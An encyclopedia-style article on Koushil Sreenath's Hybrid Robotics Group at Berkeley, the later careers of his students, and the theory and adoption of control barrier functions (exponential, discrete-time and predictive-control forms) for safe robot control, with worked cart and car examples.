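# Koushil Sreenath's students and their influence on safety-critical control in robotics

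## The laboratory, its former members and the control barrier function

Koushil Sreenath is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he leads the Hybrid Robotics Group. The group designs controllers for two-legged and four-legged walking robots, self-driving cars, and drones that carry hanging loads, all of which can fall or crash because of a small error. Control theorists know the group mainly for its work on the control barrier function (CBF), a mathematical condition that keeps a robot out of states its designer has declared unsafe. Sreenath and his students extended the CBF, which others invented, to situations that the basic form does not cover. Some of those students now run their own laboratories.

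Sreenath received his doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science from the University of Michigan in 2011. *Koushil Sreenath*, a profile by the University of California research institute CITRIS, highlights his work on MABEL, a two-legged walking robot that appeared on CNN and the Discovery Channel. He was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab from 2011 to 2013 and an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University from 2013 to 2017, before moving to Berkeley. In *Challenges of Control Barrier Functions*, a 2022 Berkeley doctoral thesis, Jun Zeng thanks him for five years of supervision, which puts the start of the Berkeley group at about 2017. The two barrier papers that later work relies on most, one with Quan Nguyen and one with Ayush Agrawal, date from 2016 and 2017, so the research began before the Berkeley laboratory.

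### How a control barrier function works

Everything starts from a function h of the robot's state x. The state is the list of numbers (positions, angles, speeds) that describes the robot at one instant. The designer chooses h to be positive wherever the robot may be, zero on the edge of that region and negative outside it. The safe set is then

C = { x : h(x) ≥ 0 }.

For a robot arm working near a person, h might be the distance between them minus a margin. Safety means that a robot that starts in C always stays in C, a property mathematicians call forward invariance. Zeng contrasts safety, meaning that bad things do not happen, with liveness, meaning that good things eventually do. People want both from a controller, since a robot that never leaves its charging dock is safe but does nothing useful.

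The controller needs a test that it can apply at each instant, without working out the whole future. Aaron Ames, Xiangru Xu, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada supplied the one in general use (Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*). Write ḣ for the rate at which h changes as the robot moves. In its simplest form the test is

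ḣ ≥ −αh,

with α a positive constant. (Ames and his co-authors allow any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) So h may fall, but never faster than in proportion to what is left of it. If h fell at exactly the permitted rate it would follow the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which shrinks for ever and never reaches zero, and a slower fall keeps h above that curve. A control barrier function is a function h for which some input to the motors can always satisfy the inequality.

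A simple example is a cart on a straight track with a wall at the end. Assuming the motor obeys speed commands directly, the input u is the cart's speed towards the wall. If h is the remaining distance d in metres, then ḣ = −u and the test becomes u ≤ αd. With α = 1 per second, the cart may move at up to 5 metres per second when it is 5 metres from the wall, 1 metre per second at 1 metre, and 0 at the wall. If a planner commands a steady 2 metres per second from 10 metres away, the barrier makes no difference for the first four seconds. The cart is then 2 metres from the wall, and the limit begins to slow it. After t more seconds, the remaining distance is 2e^(−t) metres, which is about 74 centimetres after one second and 10 centimetres after three.

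The constant α determines how late the cart brakes. With α = 0.5 the cart starts to slow four metres from the wall, and its deceleration peaks at 1 metre per second squared. With α = 4 it keeps full speed until half a metre from the wall and then has to brake at 8 metres per second squared. The theoretical guarantee is the same in both cases, but a small motor may well not manage the harder braking.

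Earlier work on barrier functions often required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere in the safe set C. On the cart, that would forbid any movement towards the wall, even from a kilometre away, and Ames and colleagues object that such conditions restrict the robot too much in the interior of C. Under Nagumo's theorem, a classical result, it is enough to have ḣ ≥ 0 on the boundary. A cart run on that rule would go at 2 metres per second right up to the wall and then have to stop dead. Such control laws jump at the boundary, and the robot can end up chattering, or switching rapidly between two commands. The Ames condition is stricter than Nagumo's rule in the interior but less strict than the earlier one. Ames and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on C, it is necessary and sufficient for forward invariance, so a designer who adopts it does not lose any safe sets.

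The inequality also helps robots that start, or get knocked, slightly outside C. There h is negative, so −αh is positive, and the inequality forces h to rise. If the "wall" is only a line painted on the floor and somebody shoves the cart over it, the inequality makes the cart back up.

### The safety filter

Most robot models fit the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state drifts on its own and g how the input pushes it. The chain rule gives

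ḣ = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u.

At any instant the controller knows x, so everything here is a fixed number or vector except u, and the barrier test is a linear inequality in u. This is what makes the method cheap. Some other controller, possibly one whose designer never thought about safety, proposes an input u_des. The safety filter then solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −αh(x).

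Minimizing a quadratic cost under linear constraints is a quadratic program (QP), and computers solve small QPs fast enough to run one at every control step. The inequality splits the space of possible inputs in two along a plane. The filter leaves a proposed input unchanged if it lies on the permitted side and otherwise moves it to the nearest point on the plane. For the cart, the solution is the smaller of u_des and αd.

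Ames and colleagues went a step further and put the robot's goal into the same program. They used a control Lyapunov function (CLF), a function V that some input can always make decrease, so that driving V to zero brings the system to its goal. In a simple version the program is

minimise ‖u‖² + pδ² subject to V̇ ≤ −cV + δ and ḣ ≥ −αh,

where c sets how fast V should fall and δ is slack: the robot may fall behind on its goal, at a price p. The barrier constraint has no slack. Their main example was adaptive cruise control. The driver sets a speed, the car in front is going slower, and the two demands conflict. The program gives up the set speed and keeps the following distance, and nobody has to write a special rule for that case. The authors tested this in simulation, along with a lane-keeping controller, and allowed for a lead car that changes speed and for limits on the force available.

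Most of the work Sreenath's students did with barriers deals with harder cases than the cart. If the motor takes a force command instead of a speed command, ḣ is minus the cart's current speed. The input does not appear in ḣ, so the filter has nothing to adjust. Nguyen and Sreenath's exponential CBF is for systems like this. Computers also act in discrete time steps, and a planner that looks several steps ahead needs a condition linking each step to the next. In *Learning-Enabled Iterative Convex Optimization for Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) credit Agrawal and Sreenath with introducing this discrete-time version, though the credit is not independent because Sreenath and Zeng co-wrote the paper. Brakes have limits, and sometimes no input satisfies both the limits and the barrier. Zeng devoted the first part of his thesis to that conflict.

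The formulas for f and g may also be wrong, in which case the filter enforces the inequality for a model that does not match the real robot. Fernando Castañeda worked on this problem in his thesis, *Safe Control of Robotic Systems under Uncertainty* (Castaneda Garcia-Rozas, 2023). He used measured data to carry guarantees over from an approximate model to the real robot.

### Where the framework came from

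Ames, Xu, Grizzle and Tabuada credited an earlier paper with first proposing the control barrier function. They added the looser condition on ḣ, the proofs about it, and the quadratic program (QP) that combines safety with a goal. The QP came from work on walking robots. Researchers had run controllers based on control Lyapunov functions (CLFs) on a biped and noticed that the CLF conditions were linear in the motor torques, so a QP could handle them. Ames and colleagues then added barrier conditions to the same program.

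Walking robots also connect Sreenath to Grizzle and Ames. Grizzle worked in the department of electrical engineering and computer science at Michigan, where Sreenath took his doctorate in the same field. According to *aaron d ames*, a short profile on Robohub, Ames took his doctorate at Berkeley in 2006, began his faculty career at Texas A&M in 2008 and focused especially on bipedal walking. By the time of the 2016 paper he was at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In 2017 Agrawal, Ames, Sreenath and Grizzle, with others, published a paper that applied control methods for walking robots to leg exoskeletons. All four also co-wrote a 2018 paper on an exoskeleton for paraplegic patients.

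Sreenath was a colleague of the people who built the control barrier function framework, and he probably heard about it well before most of the field did. When a group connected to Ames or Grizzle adopts one of his laboratory's barrier functions, old working ties may explain part of the choice. Adoption by groups without such ties is better evidence that the method itself was useful.

### The people

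The table lists each person's latest post documented in a thesis, paper, institutional page or personal page, with its date. Several entries are probably out of date.

| Person | Degree | Thesis subject, or main subject of papers | Last documented post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quan Nguyen | PhD, Carnegie Mellon, 2017 | Control of bipedal robots | Assistant professor, University of Southern California (August 2020) |
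| Ayush Agrawal | MS, Carnegie Mellon; doctoral study at Berkeley | Legged robots, predictive control, reinforcement learning | PhD candidate, Berkeley (undated) |
| Jun Zeng | PhD, Berkeley, 2022 | Feasibility, obstacle avoidance and navigation with CBFs | No employer documented; Berkeley address on a paper (2024) |
| Fernando Castañeda | PhD, Berkeley, 2023 | Safe control with uncertain models | Researcher, NVIDIA (November 2025) |
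| Bike Zhang | Doctoral study at Berkeley | Control theory combined with machine learning | PhD student, Berkeley (2023) |
| Zhongyu Li | PhD, Berkeley, 2025 | Reinforcement learning for bipedal robots | Assistant professor, Chinese University of Hong Kong (2025) |
| Jason Choi | PhD, Berkeley, 2025, advised jointly with Claire Tomlin | Safety guarantees for learning systems | Assistant professor, University of California, Los Angeles (November 2025) |
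| Lizhi Yang | BS, Berkeley, 2022 | Legged robots (undergraduate research) | PhD student, Caltech (degree expected 2027) |

Nguyen has been independent the longest. Jones (2020) reports in *Walking, Climbing, Leaping Robots!*, a news article from his university, that Nguyen won a best dissertation award at Carnegie Mellon, spent a year and a half at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and started at the University of Southern California in the fall of 2019. Jones credits him with the first successful experiment in which a biped walked dynamically over stepping stones of different heights, and with getting a 100-pound four-legged robot to jump onto a 30-inch desk. The current description of his Dynamic Robotics and Control Lab says that it develops control algorithms for very agile and robust locomotion, using nonlinear control, trajectory optimisation and machine learning. The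 description does not mention safety, but crossing stepping stones is a kind of safety problem because a robot that misses a stone falls.

Li and Choi both name safety explicitly in describing their work. Li, whose CV lists Sreenath as his doctoral adviser from 2019, wants to make legged, humanoid and other bio-inspired robots agile and robust enough to be useful outside the laboratory. His CUHK staff page, *LI Zhongyu 李鐘毓*, lists "Safety-Critical Control" as one of four research interests. Choi's SCI (Safety and Collective Intelligence) Autonomy Lab studies how robots and aircraft can make safer decisions and coordinate with one another. It plans to work on safety constraints that a system builds and updates from recorded trajectories, and on air traffic dense enough for on-demand air taxis. Of the three new groups, Choi's is the closest in subject to the barrier work at Berkeley, but Tomlin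 also advised him, so the laboratory's aims cannot all be attributed to Sreenath.

Two others moved towards learned control of humanoids. Castañeda shares first authorship of *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, November 2025) with four NVIDIA colleagues. *SONIC* trained a single neural network to make a humanoid copy human movement, using 700 hours of motion capture and 128 graphics processors running for a week. The physical robot then reproduced 123 of 124 test motions. It is fairly safe to assume that this is the same Castañeda, because a bibliographic record, *Fernando Castañeda*, lists both the Berkeley barrier papers and GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots. The NVIDIA team connected the successor to GR00T N1 to its controller.

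Zhang was still Sreenath's student in 2023, when he gave a workshop talk on a walking controller for the humanoid robot Digit. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with Transformers* explains that he and his colleagues trained the controller entirely in simulation and then ran it on the real robot without further adjustment. His publication record, *Bike Zhang*, runs to 2024 and includes the Berkeley Humanoid, a robot that Sreenath's group built for research on learned control. Both projects aim to make a robot move well by training on a great deal of data, which differs somewhat from providing the guarantees that CBFs were meant to give. A former member's later career is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that he carried the barrier methods into his later work.

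Zeng's and Agrawal's later careers are hard to trace. Zeng's web page, last updated in September 2022, mentions internships at the self-driving companies Waymo and PlusAI and the car-parts maker Valeo, but no job after the doctorate. The 2024 paper with Liu and colleagues lists him at Berkeley, but that may only reflect where he did the work. Agrawal came to Berkeley after his master's degree at Carnegie Mellon, and Zeng still listed him among his main collaborators in the laboratory in 2022. The Berkeley thesis *Model-Based Design for Legged Robots* is quite likely Agrawal's. It covers running on precisely placed footholds, the subject of a 2019 paper by Agrawal and Sreenath. It also covers reward functions built from CLFs and CBFs, and Castaneda Garcia-Rozas thanks an "Ayush" for long discussions of reinforcement learning for walking robots.

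Yang joined the group as an undergraduate in May 2019 and worked on legged robots until August 2022, then went to Caltech for a doctorate in mechanical engineering. He is the only person in the table who went next to the university where Ames was working when the 2016 paper appeared. It is harder to say whether the group's postdoctoral researchers spread its methods. Zeng thanks three members who already held doctorates, including Guofan Wu, but does not give their positions.

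A second generation of students includes Chuong Nguyen, who worked on aggressive manoeuvres for legged robots during his doctorate in Quan Nguyen's laboratory. He is now a visiting researcher at Princeton University, where he works with Jaime Fisac on safe reinforcement learning for humanoids.

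## Exponential control barrier functions and their use by other groups

The cart in the earlier example could be given a speed directly, but a car's pedals set its acceleration. Suppose a car is on a straight road with a wall at the 10-metre mark, and has position x, speed v and acceleration u. The obvious safety function is the distance left, h = 10 − x, which changes at the rate ḣ = −v. The basic test ḣ ≥ −αh then becomes v ≤ αh, which limits the speed the car already has and does not contain u.

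Differentiating once more gives ḧ = −u, which contains the input. The relative degree of h is the number of times h must be differentiated before the input appears, so it is one for the cart and two for the car. Robots are mostly like the car, because motors produce torques, torques produce accelerations, and the limits people care about are usually on position.

Two methods for such limits existed before Nguyen and Sreenath published the exponential CBF in 2016, according to *Control Barrier Functions*, a 2019 survey by Ames, Coogan and colleagues, including Sreenath. One handled only position limits with relative degree two. The other used backstepping, a recursive design technique that in principle covers any relative degree, but it is hard to carry out above two and nobody had tried it there. The exponential CBF grew out of the position-limit method and works for any relative degree.

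### The construction

Take a function h with relative degree r, and stack it with its first r − 1 derivatives:

η = (h, ḣ, …, h^(r−1)).

None of these contains the input, so the controller can compute them all from the current state. The next derivative is where the input comes in. It has the form a(x) + b(x)u, with b(x) not zero, and the exponential barrier condition is

a(x) + b(x)u ≥ −Kη,

where K = (k₁, …, k_r) is a row of constant gains. The condition is linear in u, so it fits into the same quadratic program as before. For r = 1 it reduces to ḣ ≥ −k₁h, the basic test.

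The remaining job is to choose K. If the condition held with equality, h would obey a linear differential equation, and its solutions would be built from exponentials e^(λt), with λ running over the roots of

λ^r + k_r λ^(r−1) + … + k₂λ + k₁ = 0.

Control engineers call these roots poles. Choosing the poles first and calculating the gains from them is a textbook technique called pole placement, and its familiarity is much of the method's appeal. *Sliding Mode Control Barrier Function* (2020) notes that the method gets its name from the exponentials.

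Ordinary stability is not enough here. A stable system with complex poles oscillates as it settles, and h would swing below zero on the way. The poles −p₁, …, −p_r therefore have to be real and negative. The proof uses a chain of functions:

ν₀ = h, ν₁ = ν̇₀ + p₁ν₀, …, ν_r = ν̇_(r−1) + p_rν_(r−1).

Multiplied out, the exponential condition is ν_r ≥ 0. Under this condition, ν_(r−1) can't fall faster than in proportion to its own value, so if it starts at or above zero, it stays there, for the same reason as in the basic CBF. The same argument then applies to ν_(r−2), and so on down to h.

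At time zero, every function from ν₀ to ν_(r−1) must be non-negative, which means p_i ≥ −ν̇_(i−1)/ν_(i−1). For the car, p₁ must be at least the initial speed divided by the initial distance to the wall, so a car that starts close to the wall and moving fast needs a large p₁. If the car starts out touching the wall and moving forward, no p₁ can keep it safe.

### When the brakes are too weak

Suppose the designer puts the car's poles at −1 and −2. Then (λ + 1)(λ + 2) = λ² + 3λ + 2, so K = (2, 3), and the condition becomes

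u ≤ 2(10 − x) − 3v.

At the starting line, with the car moving at 2 metres per second, this permits an acceleration of up to 14 metres per second squared, which no ordinary car will reach. At x = 6 and v = 4, the right-hand side is 8 − 12 = −4, so the car must brake at 4 metres per second squared. If its brakes can only provide 3, the quadratic program has no solution, even though the car could still stop in time. Braking at 3 from that speed takes 2.7 metres, and there are 4 metres left.

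The gains cause the problem. With both poles at −1.5, the condition is u ≤ 2.25(10 − x) − 3v. At the same point, this means braking at exactly 3 metres per second squared, and steadily less after that, so the same brakes can provide the braking the filter requires all the way to the wall.

How the car got there also matters. If it had been cruising at 4 metres per second with the original filter running, the filter would have started braking 6 metres from the wall and never braked harder than 2 metres per second squared. The car would have slowed to about 3.3 metres per second by the time it was 4 metres from the wall. The conflict arises if something suddenly steps into the road or somebody turns the filter on late. With these two poles, the hardest braking on a normal approach is numerically half the cruising speed, so brakes capable of 3 metres per second squared are enough for cruising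 speeds up to 6 metres per second.

The pole-placement theorem assumes that a large enough input is available, so a designer has to check the gains separately against the car's brakes, its top speed and the shortest warning it will get. Researchers have since proposed several remedies for conflicts of this kind, many of them within predictive control.

### Stepping stones

Nguyen and Sreenath mainly used the new condition for walking on stepping stones. Barrier functions are an awkward fit for this task because a barrier applies at every instant, while the position of the foot only matters when it lands.

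In *3D Dynamic Walking on Stepping Stones with Control Barrier Functions*, Nguyen, Hereid and colleagues (2016) made the robot's foot land on the stone by requiring it to stay inside one circle and outside another throughout the step. Both circles lie in the vertical plane in which the leg swings. The region between them narrows towards the ground, and at ground level the only part of it in front of the robot is the stone, so a foot that obeys both constraints must land there. Each constraint compares the foot's distance from a circle's centre with the circle's radius. It therefore limits position and has relative degree two, so the exponential CBF applies directly. Two more circles controlled the width of the step.

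They tested the controller in simulation on DURUS, a humanoid with 23 degrees of freedom but only 15 motor-driven joints, walking at 0.6 metres per second. Its normal gait had steps 36.6 centimetres long and 23.3 wide. With stones placed at random and a tolerance of 2.5 centimetres either way, the robot could handle step lengths from 24 to 47 centimetres while widths also varied from 20 to 33. When only the length varied, it could handle 22 to 50 centimetres. Beyond those limits, each step ended too far from the normal gait for the next one to recover. They also acknowledged that the program could become infeasible when the motors reached their limits, and they let it adjust one of the gains as it ran to make this rarer.

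Nguyen, Da and colleagues (2016) addressed the narrow range of step lengths in a companion paper, *Dynamic Walking on Stepping Stones with Gait Library and Control Barrier*. They computed five gaits in advance, with steps from 8 to 72 centimetres, and interpolated between them according to the distance to the next stone. The barrier then corrected where the foot landed. They simulated a two-dimensional model of MARLO, a 63-kilogram biped, on 100 random courses for each range of step lengths. Every course had ten stones, each 5 centimetres long, and a run succeeded if the robot landed on every stone and stayed within the friction limit.

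| Step lengths (cm) | Gait library only | Barrier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–70 | 1% | 44% | 100% |
| 30–80 | 1% | 17% | 100% |
| 20–90 | 1% | 3% | 97% |
| 10–100 | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The middle column shows that the barrier's "guarantee" has limits in practice. The barrier alone was perfect when the stones were close to evenly spaced, but nearly useless when the spacing varied a lot, because the single gait underneath it was too far from what the stones required. A safety filter depends heavily on the controller it filters. The gait library alone did even worse, mostly because the robot slipped or scuffed its foot when changing gaits. Together, the barrier and the gait library also managed a course with 2-centimetre stones and steps of 10 to 100 centimetres.

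Neither paper includes a test on a physical robot. The stepping-stone walk on real hardware that established Nguyen's reputation was a separate experiment. The two papers are still reasonable evidence that the method scales, since a humanoid with 23 degrees of freedom is a much harder case than a car on a line.

### More general forms

The exponential CBF has constant gains, and a natural question is whether it needs them. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, showed that it does not. They kept the chain of functions and replaced each constant with a function:

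ψ₀ = h, ψᵢ = ψ̇ᵢ₋₁ + αᵢ(ψᵢ₋₁),

where each αᵢ is differentiable, strictly increasing and zero at zero. The condition on the input is that the last ψ must be non-negative. If every αᵢ is a straight line, αᵢ(s) = kᵢs, the result is exactly Nguyen and Sreenath's condition, and Xiao and Belta say so in a remark. Their high-order CBF also allows h to depend on time, so the safe region can move.

Choosing a nonlinear α₁ changes how fast the system may approach the boundary from different distances. For the car, α₁(h) = h permits an approach at up to 10 metres per second from 10 metres away, and at up to 0.5 metres per second from half a metre away. With α₁(h) = h², the limits are 100 and 0.25 metres per second, so the quadratic filter intervenes later but is stricter near the boundary. Xiao and Belta compared square-root, linear and quadratic functions on a cruise-control problem and found that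 the results depended heavily on the choice. They also multiplied each function by a coefficient, which the designer can reduce until the condition no longer conflicts with the car's braking limits.

Xiao and Belta worked at Boston University, and neither belonged to Sreenath's laboratory. Their work is a very clear case of documented influence because they name the exponential control barrier function, reproduce it as a special case and say what they changed.

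In *High-order Barrier Functions*, Tan, Shaw Cortez and Dimarogonas of the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm studied what happens when a disturbance pushes the system out of the safe set. Xiao and Belta's functions are defined only for values of zero and above, so their condition is undefined once one of the ψ's goes negative. Tan and colleagues extended the functions to negative values and proved that the system then returns towards the set the filter protects, or to a slightly larger set around it if a small disturbance persists. The protected set is the one where h and all the intermediate ψ's are non-negative, and it is usually smaller than the safe set the designer specified. The exponential CBF uses linear functions, which already extend to negative values, so the proof covers it too.

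### The objection from Ong and colleagues

All these constructions in effect divide by b(x), the factor that multiplies the input. For the car, b(x) is −1 everywhere, so this causes no difficulty. In other problems b(x) passes through zero, and Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints* that high-order CBFs can then fail. Their example is a double integrator, a system like the car in which the input sets the acceleration, and the input needed to satisfy the condition can grow without bound.

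A track with a wall 10 metres to either side of its midpoint is enough to see the problem. A designer might cover both walls with the single function h = 100 − x². Then ḣ = −2xv and ḧ = −2v² − 2xu, and with the same poles as before the condition is

−2v² − 2xu − 6xv + 2(100 − x²) ≥ 0.

At the midpoint, x is zero, so u drops out and the condition reduces to v² ≤ 100. If the car crosses the midpoint at 12 metres per second, no input satisfies the condition. Near the midpoint, u has a tiny coefficient, so the condition requires large accelerations even though both walls are about 10 metres away. At the same speed, the car must accelerate forwards at about 404 metres per second squared ten centimetres before the midpoint and brake at about 476 ten centimetres after it.

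Giving each wall its own barrier easily avoids this problem. But if a drone has to stay inside a round area and h = R² − (distance from the centre)², the gradient of h is also zero at the centre, and there are no separate walls to give their own barriers.

The remedy that Ong and colleagues propose is the rectified CBF. In simplified form, for relative degree two, it replaces h with

h_R = h − Γ(−(ḣ + αh)),

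where Γ is an activation function: zero for negative arguments and smoothly rising for positive ones. As long as the system passes the basic test, ḣ + αh is positive, the penalty vanishes and the filter leaves the input alone. Once the system approaches the boundary too fast, the penalty becomes active. Since the penalty depends on speed, its rate of change contains the input, and h_R behaves like an ordinary barrier with relative degree one.

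On the track, with α = 1, the car crossing the middle at 12 metres per second is now unrestricted until about 3.6 metres past it, where the coefficient of u is well away from zero. Stopping in the remaining 6.4 metres still requires braking at more than 11 metres per second squared, which is too much for most cars. The rectified form removes the flat spot, but the designer still has to choose α to suit the car's braking limit.

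Ong and colleagues extended the idea to higher relative degrees and to systems whose inputs appear after different numbers of differentiations, and illustrated it with an aircraft control problem. Tan and colleagues addressed the same weakness differently, using a truncating function that allows b(x) to be zero in parts of the safe region.

Ames co-wrote the rectified CBF paper, as well as the survey that presents the exponential CBF and the DURUS paper that used it. The criticism is serious for anyone who chooses a convenient h without checking where its gradient vanishes. It matters little for a single wall or a minimum height, where b(x) keeps its sign, and many practical constraints are of this kind.

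### In software and on newer robots

Commercial engineering software now includes the exponential CBF. MathWorks' *Enforce Safety Constraints with Control Barrier Functions*, from the R2026b documentation for its Simulink tools, describes a block for relative degrees one to four. The user supplies the derivatives of h and the pole values, and the block solves the quadratic program at each step. A worked example applies the exponential form to a two-link robot arm. The documentation warns that the filtered system may lose properties of the original controller, such as its stability margins. It describes the gains only as making the system stable, but the theorem requires more, so a user who chose stable but complex poles would lose the safety guarantee.

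The MathWorks page cites only Xiao and Belta's journal article on the high-order CBF. Yet it uses the name "exponential CBF" and defines it by the existence of a row vector K_α, with the same symbol and nearly the same sentence as the 2019 survey. The idea came from Nguyen and Sreenath, but the more general version now gets the credit. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) also introduces the high-order CBF first and the exponential one as its linear special case. Citations of the 2016 paper alone would probably understate how many people use the method.

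In *Modular Safety-Critical Control of Legged Robots*, Tosun and Samur (2023) of Boğaziçi University in Istanbul built a filter that sits between any existing walking controller and the motors. Their h is the height of a swinging foot minus the clearance it needs at that moment in the step. Like the stepping-stone constraints, this constraint limits the position of a foot and has relative degree two, and they handle it with the same two-stage condition. In a simulation of the Unitree A1, a 12-kilogram quadruped, the filter lifted the foot over an obstacle while changing the original commands very little. They intended the filter particularly for learned controllers, which often perform best but come without guarantees.

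The most recent examples involve drones and cars. *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the exponential form to turn a simple constraint into a barrier with relative degree one, then assumes that the starting conditions hold. *Provable Probabilistic Safety and Feasibility-Assured Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, calls the exponential CBF "particularly popular" for systems with high relative degree and describes conflicts between constraints as a common problem. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (September 2026) implements the exponential CBF for a self-driving car as one of two options, alongside a newer barrier function that uses a truncated Taylor series.

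## Barrier functions in discrete time and in predictive control

The barrier conditions described so far assume a fresh input at every instant, but a computer holds each input until the next step. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, therefore dropped the rate of change of h and compared its value at one step with its value at the next:

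h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x_k), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

In one step, h may fall by at most a fraction γ of its current value. If h = 10 and γ = 0.2, then h must be at least 8 after one step, 6.4 after two and 5.12 after three. If h falls only to 9 on the first step, it must be at least 7.2 after the second. A robot that starts in the safe set is still in it at every later step, because h cannot become negative. The condition does not cover the time between steps, so the steps have to be short. A cart moving at 2 metres per second with steps of a tenth of a second travels 20 centimetres between checks.

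The constant γ limits how fast h can shrink, as α does in the continuous test. Over a step of length Δt, the continuous test allows h to fall to e^(−αΔt) times its starting value, which corresponds to γ = 1 − e^(−αΔt). With α = 1 per second and steps of 0.1 seconds, γ is about 0.095.

The optimisation is harder in discrete time. The continuous-time condition is linear in the input u, even when h is nonlinear. In discrete time, the controller has to evaluate h at the state the input will lead to, so any nonlinearity in h or the robot's dynamics carries over into the constraint. Suppose a robot at position p obeys velocity commands and has to avoid a round obstacle of radius r centred at the origin, with h = |p|² − r². After one time step, h is |p + uΔt|² − r², which is quadratic in u. The permitted inputs are those that land the robot outside the circle. Inputs that take the robot to the left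 and right of the obstacle may both be permitted, but their average can land it inside. This can't happen in a quadratic program with linear constraints, because the average of two permitted inputs is always permitted.

Agrawal and Sreenath formulated the problem as a nonlinear program. They showed that under certain conditions it becomes a quadratically constrained quadratic program, which has a quadratic cost and allows quadratic constraints. They applied the method to a three-dimensional biped with many joints, navigating among moving obstacles that made the safety constraints change with time.

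### Planning with the barrier

The 2017 controller combines a barrier and a CLF in one program, as in continuous time, and looks one step ahead. Model predictive control (MPC) instead plans N steps ahead, applies the first input and then plans again from wherever the robot has got to. Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, put the barrier condition on every step of the plan. Their MPC-CBF solves

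minimise p(x_N) + Σ q(x_k, u_k)

subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), the limits on states and inputs, and h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x_k) for k = 0, …, N − 1.

The cost q penalises effort and distance from the goal at each step, and p penalises the distance that remains at the end of the plan.

Predictive controllers usually handle obstacles with a plain distance constraint, h(x_k) ≥ 0, at each planned step. Suppose a cart is 3 metres from a wall, moving at 2 metres per second, and plans five steps of 0.2 seconds. The plan covers 2 metres, so no planned position touches the wall and the constraint has no effect. With a longer plan, the constraint would take effect sooner, but the plan would take longer to compute. With the barrier condition and γ = 0.1, the cart may cover at most a tenth of the remaining distance, 0.3 metres, in the first step. It must therefore slow to 1.5 metres per second immediately,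 even though the wall is beyond the end of its plan.

With γ = 1, the barrier condition becomes h(x_{k+1}) ≥ 0, which is the distance constraint shifted by one step. A smaller γ makes the robot react earlier and keep further away, but also makes it more likely that no plan satisfies all the constraints.

The first test in simulation was a double integrator in the plane. It had to travel from (−5, −5) to the origin around an obstacle of radius 1.5 metres, using steps of 0.2 seconds and accelerations of at most 1 in each direction. With γ = 0.4, the one-step controller swerved only when it was close to the obstacle, and MPC-CBF with N = 1 behaved almost identically. With N = 8, MPC-CBF turned earlier, and it was the only one of the three to reach the goal in the time allowed. Zeng and colleagues then compared barrier and distance constraints:

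| Constraint | Steps planned | γ | Mean solving time (s) | Closest approach (m) | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 5 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 1.483 | 7.620 |
| Barrier | 5 | 0.3 | 0.028 | 0.441 | 8.314 |
| Barrier | 5 | 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.110 | 8.813 |
| Distance | 5 | – | no solution | – | – |
| Distance | 7 | – | 0.033 | 0.000 | 9.102 |
| Distance | 15 | – | 0.048 | 0.000 | 8.537 |
| Distance | 30 | – | 0.062 | 0.000 | 8.528 |

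The barrier saves only a little time. The distance planner with the shortest workable horizon needed 33 milliseconds, against 28 with the barrier, and solving times varied by more than that difference from step to step. The closest approaches to the obstacle differ a lot, but the comparison is a bit unfair to the distance planners, since most engineers would add a safety margin. The better argument for the barrier is that the planner turns earlier. Even when it planned 30 steps, or six seconds, ahead, the distance planner did not visibly avoid the obstacle until it was near.

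In the second test, a simulated car on a track overtook two others. Its controller planned 12 steps ahead, ten times a second, and aimed for 0.6 metres per second. The other cars moved at 0.2 metres per second, one on each side of the centre line. Each had its own barrier, a fourth-power function whose boundary is roughly a rectangle around the car. The controlled car passed one on the right and the other on the left. Zeng and colleagues call this competitive racing, but the other cars held their speed and their line, and the controller knew exactly where they were. The test shows that MPC-CBF can handle moving obstacles and realistic car dynamics, but provides little evidence of how it would handle opponents who react.

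### When no input is good enough

As with the exponential CBF, the main weakness of all these methods is feasibility. Suppose the cart from the wall example can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. If it is 3 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, full braking leaves it 2.62 metres away after one step. With γ = 0.1 the barrier requires 2.7 metres, so the program has no solution, although the cart needs only 2 metres to stop. With γ = 0.2 the barrier requires 2.4 metres, and full braking satisfies it at every step until the cart stops.

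Zeng and colleagues point out that a hand-tuned value of γ that works in one state may fail a few seconds later. They describe choosing γ automatically as an open problem.

The optimal-decay CBF leaves the choice to the optimiser. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility*, went back to continuous time and changed the test to

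ḣ ≥ −ωα(h),

where ω is a new variable that the program chooses together with u. A term p_ω(ω − ω₀)² in the cost discourages it from straying from its normal value ω₀, usually 1. If the brakes cannot meet the original condition, the program raises ω and lets h fall faster.

They proved that this program has exactly one solution if the motors' permitted inputs form a convex set and h is strictly positive. When h is positive, a large enough ω makes the right-hand side as negative as necessary, so some permitted input satisfies the test. But when h = 0, ω is multiplied by zero and has no effect. The program may therefore be solvable at every instant until the robot reaches the boundary, moving too fast for any permitted input to satisfy the test. The guarantee is "point-wise", meaning that it covers each state separately rather than the whole trajectory. Covering the whole trajectory requires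 the robot to start inside a smaller set that the controller can keep it in, and computing such a set is usually intractable for nonlinear systems.

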